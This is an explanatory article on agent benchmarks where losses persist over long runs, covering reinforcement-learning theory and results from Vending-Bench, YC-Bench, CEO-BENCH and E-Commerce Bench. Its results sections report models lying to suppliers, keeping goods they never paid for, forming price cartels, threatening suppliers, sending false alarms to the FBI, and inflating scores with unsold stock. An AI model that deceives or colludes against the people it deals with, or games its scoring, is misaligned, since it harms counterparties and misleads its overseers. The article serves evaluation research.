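# Long-running agent environments in which losses and damage persist

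## What it means for losses to persist through an episode

An agent environment is a simulated or real setting in which an AI system takes a series of actions and has to deal with the results. Developers use these environments to train and test AI agents. A typical one contains a code repository with a bug to fix, or a copy of a booking website where the agent must find the cheapest listing. After each attempt, the software restores the starting state, which undoes anything the agent broke, spent or promised.

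A smaller family of environments runs for a simulated year, or for weeks of real time, without that restoration. An agent that overpays a supplier has less cash for the rest of the run, and an agent that deletes a file has to continue without it. The best-known example is *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, runs a simulated vending machine business. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar benchmark, contrasts such simulations with tests that end when a task, dialogue or transaction is complete, since a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. These environments are of interest partly because an agent that has to live with its losses may take more care to avoid them.

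### Agents, rewards and resets

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score better. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, reduces every such problem to three signals: states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent receives the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a number, and the new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and a good policy makes the expected return, or sum of rewards, as large as possible. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A debt, a grudge or a missing file is therefore part of the state from which the agent takes every later action.

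An episode, or run, is one continuous stretch of acting from a starting state to an end. Its length in steps, simulated days or tokens is the horizon. When the episode ends, a reset returns the environment to its starting state, so nothing carries over to the next episode. A persistent consequence is a change that the agent causes and that lasts for the rest of the episode, affecting what the agent can do later. The reset erases it, so a loss can last only as long as the designers let the episode run.

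Language models fit this scheme with a few adjustments. In the usual set-up, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a single reward arrives when the model stops writing. A reward given once, for the final state, is called a terminal reward. In business simulations it is often net worth, meaning cash plus the value of goods held. An agent with tools also changes things outside its own text. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering from crashes during training, notes that tool actions alter files and running programs, which affects later actions and rewards. Even a short coding exercise therefore has some persistence, but it ends before the consequences have time to build up.

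Trainers have good reasons to reset the environment after each attempt. *ME-VLM* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which each rollout (one recorded episode used to update or score a model) starts from a reproducible snapshot in its own sandbox. The system then discards or resets that sandbox so that side effects do not leak into other rollouts. Several widely used training algorithms also learn by comparing attempts at the same task, which only makes sense if the attempts start from the same state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents in training cannot safely experiment on production databases, live websites and financial systems.

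But the real world does not provide resets. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a robot learning to clean and organise a home, and argues that the episodic setting hides the drawbacks of assuming that someone will put everything back after each episode. Algorithms developed with resets can perform poorly without them.

### Training and testing

The same environment can be used to train a model or to test it, and the purpose affects what a result means. In training, a grader scores the model's attempts, and an algorithm uses the scores to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies become more frequent. In a test, the grader only records the score. For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups. They found that training was the main use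 of the environments these firms sell, and one startup employee estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. Published work on long runs with lasting losses, however, consists mostly of tests on finished models.

A model that goes bankrupt in a test may write itself a note and do better in the next simulated month, but its weights don't change. The test therefore measures how much prudence the model already had, where prudence means giving up some expected gain, or paying for a check or a reserve, to make lasting losses less likely. A test score cannot show whether training with persistent losses produces prudence.

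### What persists, and how bad it gets

The easiest consequences to see are losses of resources, such as cash, stock, time, or a character's health in a game. The agent can usually look up how much is left, and the designer can count it.

Damage to relationships is harder to see. If the agent breaks a promise to a counterparty (anyone it deals with, such as a supplier, customer, employee or rival), the counterparty remembers, but the effect may show only weeks later as a worse price or an unanswered email. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an environment as a partially observable process, one whose full state the agent cannot see. Lost trust is a good example of why that definition is needed.

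*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas a deleted record or a committed payment stays in effect whatever the agent does next. Records include files, database entries, sent messages and signed orders. An early mistake of this sort also limits which corrections are possible later, so the damage includes all its later effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context from the state of the world. Operators can always roll back the context by cutting text, but they can roll back the world only in part, so an email stays sent even after they erase it from the agent's context.

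All of these can suffer damage. Some damage can be repaired with money or effort, as when a shop refunds a customer or an engineer restores a backup. Some is permanent but survivable, as when a supplier raises its prices for good. The worst is ruin, a state such as bankruptcy or death from which the agent cannot continue or recover. The boundary between the first two depends partly on the cost of repair, so *Revisable by Design* calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would cost too much.

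An irreversible change is not always harmful. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee. It also offers a stricter test, under which an environment is recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. By that test, permanently losing one supplier does no long-run harm if an equally good one is available.

Theories of learning have mostly assumed that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) observes that the usual guarantees for exploration require every state to be reachable from every other, while most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, treat periodic resets as another form of the same assumption.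 They give the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell them apart, and without a reset, trying one may leave it with low reward permanently. With resets, the agent can take the bad action, collect a low score and start again. Their solution for the case without resets is to let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations.

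### A worked example

Suppose an agent does a series of tasks, each with a reward of 10. Before delivering each one, it can run a check that catches every error but reduces the reward by 1. If it skips the check, the task fails 5% of the time and the agent gets no reward for it.

With a reset after each task, checking earns 10 − 1 = 9, while skipping earns 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. The agent should therefore always skip, and a training process that rewards a higher average will push it towards skipping.

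If a failure ends the run as well as forfeiting that task's pay, the best choices can be found by backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. With one task left, there is no later pay to lose, so skipping the check is still best and the expected pay is 9.5. With two tasks left, checking earns 9 now and keeps the expected 9.5 from the last task, for a total of 18.5. Skipping gives a 95% chance of getting 10 now and keeping the same 9.5, for an expected total of 18.525. Skipping is therefore slightly better with two tasks left, but checking is better with three.

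| Tasks left | Value if the agent checks now | Value if it skips now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 | skip |
| 2 | 18.5 | 18.525 | skip |
| 3 | 27.525 | 27.099 | check |
| 4 | 36.525 | 35.649 | check |

Checking is worthwhile when the rest of the run after the current task is worth more than 10, because a 5% chance of losing that amount plus the current task's 10 lowers the expected score by more than the check does. The best policy is to check every time except in the last two tasks, which earns an average of 90.5 over ten tasks. An agent that never checks averages 76.2 and has only a 60% chance of getting through all ten.

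Caution became the best policy in this example only because failure now takes away the agent's future earnings. The agent still maximises its average earnings, with no added penalty for failure and no risk-averse objective that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

The severity of the damage also matters. Suppose instead that failure forfeits the pay and brings a single repair bill, after which work continues as before. The agent should check if the bill exceeds 10 and skip the check if it is smaller, however many tasks remain. If failure instead adds a permanent surcharge of 1 to every later task, the total damage depends on how many tasks follow. Checking is then worthwhile early in a long run, breaks even on the eleventh task from the end, and is not worthwhile on the last ten. Ruin makes checking worthwhile until two tasks remain, so the milder permanent loss leaves many more tasks unchecked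 at the end of the run.

### The end of the horizon

The skipped checks at the end of the run are an example of the end-of-horizon effect. A loss that lasts until the end of the episode has little effect when the end is close, so an agent that can track the time left has less reason to avoid such a loss as the end approaches.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give a minimal example. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap that gives a reward of 1 on entry and −1 at every step after that. The best policy is to wait until the last moment and jump, because the episode ends before the penalties begin. They also saw this effect in small control programs they trained, which were far simpler than language models. A simulated one-legged robot that received the remaining time as an input learned to hop along and then throw itself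 forward as time ran out. This gained distance, but the robot would have fallen over had the simulation continued.

Pardo and colleagues propose a change to the training algorithm for tasks that have no real deadline. When a time limit ends an episode, the algorithm adds an estimate of what the final state would have been worth if the run had continued. A hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps kept going for at least a million steps. A similar correction for a business simulation would have to value the trust and working records left at the end, which a final count of cash and stock omits.

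Relationships can unravel further than they do in the task example. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the proof for a game in which a player who helps another gives something up and earns only future goodwill. In the last round goodwill is worthless, so a self-interested player refuses to help. Everyone can foresee that refusal, so goodwill is also worthless in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the task example, the unraveling stops after two steps because survival gives access to pay that does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

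Language models do not reliably follow this logic. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games. Some stopped cooperating at the end, while others still mostly cooperated in the final round, when nobody could punish them for defecting. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no backward induction in the smaller models it tested, even when the last round was announced. Both papers tested models that had already been trained, so neither shows what a model would do after long training in an environment with a fixed end date.

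Hiding when the run will end is one way to restore the incentive. If the run continues with a fixed probability after each successful task, no task is known to be the last. In the example above, checking every time is then the best policy if the chance of another task is above 10/19, or about 53%.

### Discounting

Many reinforcement learning problems have no final step, and the sum of rewards could then grow without limit. The standard remedy is a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times its size, the one after that γ², and so on. A lasting loss of L at every step is therefore valued at

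L + γL + γ²L + … = L/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 that is 100 times L, at 0.95 it is 20 times L, and at 0.5 only twice L. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, interprets discounting by γ as assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent that discounts heavily therefore behaves as though the interaction is always likely to end soon.

Suppose an agent can gain 30 today by cheating a supplier, who will then charge it 1 more per day for a year. The extra charges total 365. With one step per day and a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the agent values them at 20 and cheats, but with γ = 0.99 it values them at about 97 and doesn't cheat.

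Current training of language models rarely has this defect. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks set γ to 1, which is safe because the episodes are finite. *ProCredit* (2026) tested one exception, γ = 0.95, at which an action taken a hundred turns before the end receives 0.6% of the credit for the final result. Raising γ to 1 improved success scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively. These scores measured task completion, and the experiment did not measure prudence.

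Even without a discount, it is hard to tell which actions in a long episode caused a loss. With γ = 1 and a single terminal reward, every action in the run receives the same return. The order that bankrupted the shop and a harmless email sent the same morning are penalized equally, and only a comparison across many rollouts can separate them.

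## Vending-Bench: a simulated year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents and lets some of them run real vending machines and shops, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. In it, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson test whether a language model can keep doing a simple job for a long time. The model runs one vending machine by ordering snacks and drinks, stocking the machine, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. None of this is difficult, but a run contains many hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil those that follow. Backlund and Petersson also chose a business because many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous involve a system that acquires money, and they wanted to measure how well models can do that.

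Andon Labs has since replaced this version with a harder one, Vending-Bench 2. Both test finished models and do not train them during a run.

### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500. The simulation deducts $2 a day as a fee for operating the machine, and it ends the run early if the agent fails to pay for ten days in a row. A round of business in *Vending-Bench* goes as follows:

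1. The agent uses a search engine to look up popular products and the email addresses of wholesalers.
2. It emails a wholesaler to ask what is for sale. Overnight a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes the reply, using facts about the real company that the software has fetched from the web.
3. To place an order, the agent sends an email with the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and an email announces them.
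4. The agent instructs a sub-agent, a separate program that stands in for a human worker or a robot, to move goods from storage to the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
5. Customers buy, and the next morning the agent receives a list of what they bought.

Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day.

A formula determines how much customers buy. GPT-4o supplies three numbers for each product: a reference price, the usual daily sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. The day's sales are then roughly

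sales = usual sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price) × weekday × month × weather × variety.

The last four terms are multipliers. A sunny weekend in June brings more customers than a rainy Monday in February. A good range of products increases sales, but too many can cut them by up to half. The software then adds random noise, rounds the result, and caps it at the machine's stock.

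Suppose a can of soda costs the agent $1 and has a reference price of $2, usual sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the other multipliers stay at 1, the agent makes a profit of $10 a day by charging $2. At $1.60 it sells 13 cans but makes only $7.80, and at $2.40 it sells 7 and makes $9.80. Cutting the price can therefore raise sales but lower profit. In the 2025 test, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sold more units than the human participant, but at prices too low for its net worth to grow much.

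### What carries over

Cash, goods in storage and in the machine, and orders on their way all carry over from day to day. An agent that overpays for one delivery has less to spend on the next. Its dealings with suppliers also have lasting effects, because it has to find a wholesaler and ask for a price list before it can order anything, and the emails remain in its inbox.

In most of the experiments, the model's context held only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so an account number from a month earlier would drop out. To compensate, the agent had a scratchpad, a store for labelled facts and a searchable database. Anything saved there lasted until the end of the run, but the agent had to look it up to use it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary to the scratchpad every day but never read one back.

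In the first version of Vending-Bench, customer demand doesn't depend on the previous day's price or on how long the machine stood empty, so a badly chosen price reduces only that day's sales. Each new run starts with $500 and no notes from the previous run.

Bankruptcy is the only form of ruin, and it depends on cash, so an agent with a full storeroom can still go bankrupt if it cannot pay the daily fee. The paper reports that every model went bankrupt in some of its runs, yet the lowest final net worth was $157.25, probably because bankrupt agents still owned goods. The fee is small enough that the starting $500 would cover it for 250 days if the agent bought nothing.

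Backlund and Petersson varied these conditions in further tests with GPT-4o mini, running each setting five times. When the agent started with only $100, it sold far fewer goods, since it had less time to make its first purchase before the money ran out. Starting with $2,500 helped only slightly. When they raised the fee to $5, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales. The agent often waited for the next day, which Backlund and Petersson suggest was because it lacked the pressure of a regular cost. The tests covered five runs per setting of one weak model, so they only hint that a steady loss can make an agent act sooner as well as more carefully.

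### The results of February 2025

Andon Labs ran each of nine models five times, with a limit of 2,000 messages per run. The score was the agent's net worth at the end of the run, which included its cash, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold goods at their wholesale purchase price.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean, $2,217.93, but its worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. OpenAI's o3-mini came second with a mean of $906.86 and a worst run of $369.05. Four of the nine models had a mean below the $500 they started with. One person with no prior knowledge of the task did the same job for five hours through a chat interface and finished with $844.05.

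Sonnet's mean was more than twice the human's score, but it came from a few very good runs. Only three of its five runs increased its net worth, compared with four of five for o3-mini. The human participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task. This is plausible, but a single human run cannot confirm it.

All the models eventually stopped selling. Sonnet lasted longest, making its last sale on day 102 on average, about four-fifths of the way through its runs. The breakdowns do not seem to be caused by a model's memory filling up, which is when older messages start to disappear. Sonnet's memory filled up on day 51, about seven weeks before its sales stopped, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku made its last sale on day 8 and did not fill its memory until day 32. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the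 day of the last sale was only 0.167, though nine averages are too few to rule out a connection. In a separate test of GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less.

### How a late delivery closed a business

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived. After placing an order, the agent received a confirmation email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it would tell the sub-agent to restock the machine. The goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the storage was still empty and the sub-agent reported an error.

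In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, this error led the agent to abandon the business. It had also misread the rules, thinking the run would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. As this mistaken deadline approached, it searched the web for emergency contacts and emailed a nonexistent executive team to warn of "immediate business collapse". By message 245 it had sent a notice that the business was closing.

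That notice had no effect on the simulation, which kept deducting $2 a day. The agent believed it had shut the business down, so it concluded that somebody was stealing from it. It complained about unauthorised charges, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the software prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that there was no business left to run and that the FBI now had all the assets. It then wrote imitation legal notices and an announcement that the business was impossible under the laws of physics. It did no more useful work before the run ended at message 1,076.

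The simulated business was financially sound throughout. By the agent's own count, it had lost $24, the equivalent of twelve daily fees, and still had $476, which is also the lowest final net worth of Sonnet's five runs. The missing goods were only late. A person would have waited for the delivery email or checked the storage again in the afternoon. In the previous section's terms, the loss was repairable at almost no cost, but the agent never tried to repair it. Its messages about the collapse stayed in its context and probably made similar messages more likely.

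Other models failed after the same misunderstanding. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for somebody to resolve the delivery problem and later spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences, which the software could not execute. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It then threatened legal action in daily emails, shortening the deadline from thirty days to one second. It finally demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50, which the supplier had delivered.

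Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages asking for something else to do. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried restocking again, and the machine began to make sales.

A final score shows little of this. Sonnet's $476 was higher than the mean net worth of four models, including GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had sold some goods. Over a short run, an agent that trades badly can lose much more than one that gives up on the first day and pays only the fees.

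### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, has the same starting balance and daily fee, but a run now lasts one simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt first. An agent that gives up therefore loses more money. If it were idle from the start, it would use up its $500 in 250 days, and its run would end soon afterwards, more than three months before the end of the year.

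The company had meanwhile learned from operating real machines, and it made the simulated world less friendly in several ways:

- Some suppliers try to exploit the agent. They quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, in which the buyer is attracted by one offer and then steered to a worse one.
- Honest suppliers also bargain for the best price they can get.
- Deliveries can be late, and a supplier that the agent has relied on for months can go out of business.
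- Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand expensive refunds.

The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders, but it still cannot see its whole history. According to an unsigned summary of the rules, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the context is limited to 69,000 tokens, and anything beyond that is trimmed automatically. The agent's instructions also state that payments are irreversible, according to the same summary.

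Because the new version has irreversible payments and dishonest suppliers, an agent can understand its situation and still lose its money by trusting the wrong company. Such losses hardly existed in the first version, where the wholesalers were imitations of real companies and most of the damage came from the agent's own confusion. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes an example from Andon Labs' notes on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model paid a supplier before it had received an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6.

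Andon Labs also changed the scoring. Under the instructions, only the agent's bank balance after one year counts, so unsold goods are worth nothing at the end. Read literally, the instructions also exclude coins left in the machine, because the agent has to collect them before they reach its account.

This removes a weakness of the old net worth formula, which counted unsold goods at their purchase price. An agent could turn all its cash into stock without changing its score, even if it had no prospect of selling the stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this to some extent in its best run in 2025. It kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage, and the growing stock counted towards its score. If "purchase price" means what the agent actually paid, overpaying also didn't lower the old score until the goods were sold. Under the new rule, an overpriced order lowers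 the score at once, and the agent can make up for it only by selling the goods.

The drawback of this clarity is a stronger end-of-horizon effect. A sensible agent will stop reordering in the last weeks and sell what it has, and it has no reason to leave the business in working order after the year ends.

### Scores up to September 2026

Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly. The table lists the mean final balance of several models that ran the business alone, without competitors.

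| Model | Developer | Tested by | Mean final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | February 2026 | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | May 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | September 2026 | $14,428 |
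| Grok 4.7 | xAI | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | $9,235 |

The last three results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 24 September. According to Andon Labs, the best models all use their tools at a steady rate for the whole year and get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. The long silences and abandoned businesses of 2025 are therefore no longer typical of the leading models.

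Each average comes from five or six runs, so small differences mean little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the leaderboard lists margins of about $2,100 and $1,200 for their scores. Newer models do not always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, averaged $5,422. xAI's Grok series improved the most, from an average of $35 with Grok 4.3, which implies that it lost nearly all of its starting money, to more than $10,000 with Grok 4.7.

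The $11,182 figure for Opus 5 comes from the single-player test, but some press reports have attributed it to Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location, can write to each other and have sometimes formed price cartels. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives it as the average with which Opus 5 won a contest of this kind against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Andon Labs lists Opus 5 at $11,181.87 on the single-player leaderboard, and the company's September post repeats the number in a chart of models that ran alone, with the arena results in a separate chart.

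Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the result of the best model, GPT-6 Astra. No person is known to have earned that much in the simulation. The only published human result is the single five-hour session from 2025, under the older and easier rules. Andon Labs has also fitted the record scores with a straight line that rises by $822 a month. At that rate the record would reach $63,000 in nearly five years, but a line through a handful of past records is a poor guide to such a long period.

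### What a high balance shows about prudence

A high final balance is some evidence of prudence, because an agent that ends the year with $15,000 must have avoided ruin and cannot have lost too much to dishonest suppliers. But the balance also depends on skill at haggling, pricing and keeping the machine stocked, so a careless agent with these skills could finish with more money than a careful agent without them.

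Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives several reasons. The most striking is that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. These losses were also large in absolute terms. In one run, a supplier persuaded it to pay more than $9,000 for a "membership", which was more than Opus 4.6 had, on average, at the end of the year.

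Paying $9,000 for the membership was clearly imprudent. The agent could have asked for references, tried a small order first or bought from another wholesaler, all of which would have cost far less. It had no way to get the money back, but the loss need not have been ruinous. Because the daily fee is only $2, an agent can survive a huge loss as long as it keeps a few hundred dollars. The risk of bankruptcy is greatest in the first weeks, when one bad order can use up most of the starting $500. Later in the year, a scam mainly reduces the final score, and an agent that cares only about its expected balance should treat it like any other expense of the same size.

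Opus 4.8 also had weaknesses unrelated to fraud. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and ended up with a dozen overlapping notes. All of these lower the final balance, so the balance alone cannot show how much of the decline came from trusting fraudulent suppliers. That requires the payment records, and comparing how much each model paid fraudulent suppliers measures prudence much more directly than the leaderboard does.

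A further test suggests that forgetfulness caused some of the problem. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 again with its reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model writes to itself before acting, at "High" instead of "Max". It did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it had produced about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context faster and forced the software to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the agent remembered less as a result. If so, the same model can look prudent or careless depending on settings that affect how much it can remember. Anthropic's changes to training may also have contributed, since Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and perhaps more trusting.

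High balances can also come from dishonesty. In one of its solo runs, Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier, understating its previous distributor's prices by about a fifth. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, which had the second-highest score so far, also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. A lie that gets a discount raises the balance just as a careful check of a supplier's record does. The agent can lose money from the lie only if the simulated supplier finds out and responds.

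Averages can also hide runs that end in ruin. Suppose one agent ends four runs with $20,000 and a fifth with $100, while another ends all five with $12,000. The first has the higher mean, $16,020, although it was nearly wiped out in one run. The leaderboard can also display the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five balances, which is about $6,900 for the first agent and $12,000 for the second.

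## Simulated startups, shops and marketplaces since Vending-Bench

The fixed cost in Vending-Bench is only $2 a day, so an agent can lose most of its money and still stay in business. Between April and August 2026, researchers released four business simulations with higher costs and other ways for an early mistake to keep doing damage. The agent runs a startup, a software company, a group of online stores or a cross-border trading shop. As with Vending-Bench, all the results come from models that had already been trained.

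### More work than the staff can finish

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a startup for one simulated year. The agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees it cannot dismiss, and six clients offer contracts. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and moves the clock forward. The company earns money only from contracts its staff finish on time, and it pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward for each late one. The score is the cash left at the end of the year, and a balance below zero ends the run.

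The company's cash, payroll, prestige and client trust all persist through the year. Every completed contract permanently raises the pay of the employees who worked on it, so payroll only rises. Prestige, a rating in each of four fields of work, gives access to better-paid contracts and falls when the company misses a deadline. Trust grows as the company completes work for a client, and at its maximum it halves the work that client's contracts require. Working for one client slightly reduces the trust of the others, so an agent that spreads its contracts widely benefits little from trust.

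About a third of the clients are adversarial. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the simulation at least triples the work, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. These clients offer high rewards and aren't labelled as adversarial, so the agent has to recognise them from their record of failed contracts. Looking up that record takes no simulated time, and the agent could do it before accepting any contract.

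Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million over three runs, and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with $1.21 million. GPT-5.4 also averaged more than $1 million. Only these three of the 12 models consistently finished above their starting capital, and seven finished below it on average. The three leaders wrote rules against the bad clients in their notes and rarely accepted those clients' contracts. Half of the models accepted such contracts more often than if they had chosen at random.

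Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went bankrupt in two of its three runs, made a different mistake. On turn 7 of one run, it correctly worked out how to check whether the staff could meet a deadline, and wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. It then had about seven tasks in progress on average, and 16 at one point.

This is so damaging because employees divide their time equally among their tasks. Suppose the staff can do 300 units of work a day, and three contracts each pay $6,000 for 1,200 units within eight days. An agent that accepts them one at a time finishes each in four days and earns $18,000 in twelve days. If it accepts all three at once and splits the staff among them, each contract advances by 100 units a day and would take twelve days. All three miss the deadline, and the company pays $6,300 in penalties after eight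 days of work. Payroll is due in either case. The company then has less cash and lower prestige, so its next contracts have to be lower-paying ones. An agent that accepts even more of them at once to catch up will fall further behind.

Sonnet failed 17 tasks, and He and colleagues found that 41% of these would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. Sonnet also stopped updating its notes, which still gave a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. The benchmark's instructions are partly responsible, because they include the advice "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". But they also explain that employees split their time, so Sonnet had enough information to reject this advice, and it did so in its notes.

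xAI's Grok 4.20 also failed to act on what it knew. Its notes correctly recorded that the company would soon run out of money. With six days of cash left, it accepted a contract from a client for whom every earlier task had failed. He and colleagues attribute 47% of all bankruptcies to undetected adversarial clients, although that percentage does not correspond to a whole number of the 14 bankruptcies they list.

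### Damage that appears weeks later

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a company that sells software subscriptions. The agent runs the company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and server capacity, funds research and negotiates with business customers. It often learns of a mistake only after several more weeks of decisions, whereas a missed deadline in YC-Bench is visible as soon as it passes. The score is again the final cash balance, and the run ends if the balance falls below zero.

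The simulation models each customer separately, with a hidden budget and a minimum quality that the customer will accept at each price. Customers review their subscriptions on their billing dates and cancel if no plan is good enough. If the agent buys too little server capacity, it saves money immediately, but the service becomes overloaded and customers leave over the following weeks as their billing dates arrive. Their dissatisfaction also lowers the company's reputation, which spreads between related groups of customers. The simulation multiplies the expected number of new prospects by a reputation factor, so a worse reputation means fewer prospects from the same advertising budget. The agent cannot see satisfaction directly and has to infer it from cancellations, support requests and simulated social media posts.

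Competitors also make part of the benefit of any improvement temporary. When the agent improves its product, they raise customers' expectations by 20 to 50% of its total improvement so far. They copy improvements aimed at one group of customers more slowly than general ones. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the competitors made the task much easier.

Only three of the 16 models finished any run above $1 million. In the best of three runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. These figures leave out failed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its average is about $3.8 million if a bankrupt run counts as zero. Fable 5 also failed once, on about day 385. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

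Chen and colleagues looked for early signs of failure by asking the agents each week to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. During the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, the three models that went bankrupt in every run. The two stronger models also spent a larger share of their advertising money on the channels that worked best. Comparing five models doesn't establish that better forecasts prevented bankruptcy, but an agent that misjudges next month's cash will struggle to judge what it can afford.

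Cautious spending was not enough. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.7 decided early to cut spending, wait and protect its cash, and it finished with about $71,000. Saving money can make lasting losses more likely, for example when the product quality budget is cut while customers are leaving.

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, in which no model they tested finished with more than its starting cash. They interpret this as a weakness in coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. But 50 days may be too short for a company that starts with no customers to recover its first investments.

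### Money that arrives too late

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of running up to four online stores. Customers' payments arrive after a delay, so a profitable business can still fail if it has to pay its bills first. The agent starts with ¥100,000, buys goods at prices it negotiates with suppliers, and sells them while promotions, storms and supply problems change demand. Its score counts the money in its bank account, in its account on the sales platform and in escrow, where the platform holds recent payments, but not the value of unsold goods. The developers include Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models are among the 18 they tested.

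The agent pays a supplier in full when they agree on a price. After the agent sells and ships the goods, the revenue stays in escrow for nine days, then moves to the platform account, from which the agent must withdraw it. In one example, an order of 40 accessories costs ¥2,447 on the first day and returns no cash until day 16. The company goes bankrupt if its bank balance is negative for ten days in a row, no matter how much money it has in escrow or the platform account. Two runs of GPT-5.5 ended this way on day 17, before they had received any revenue.

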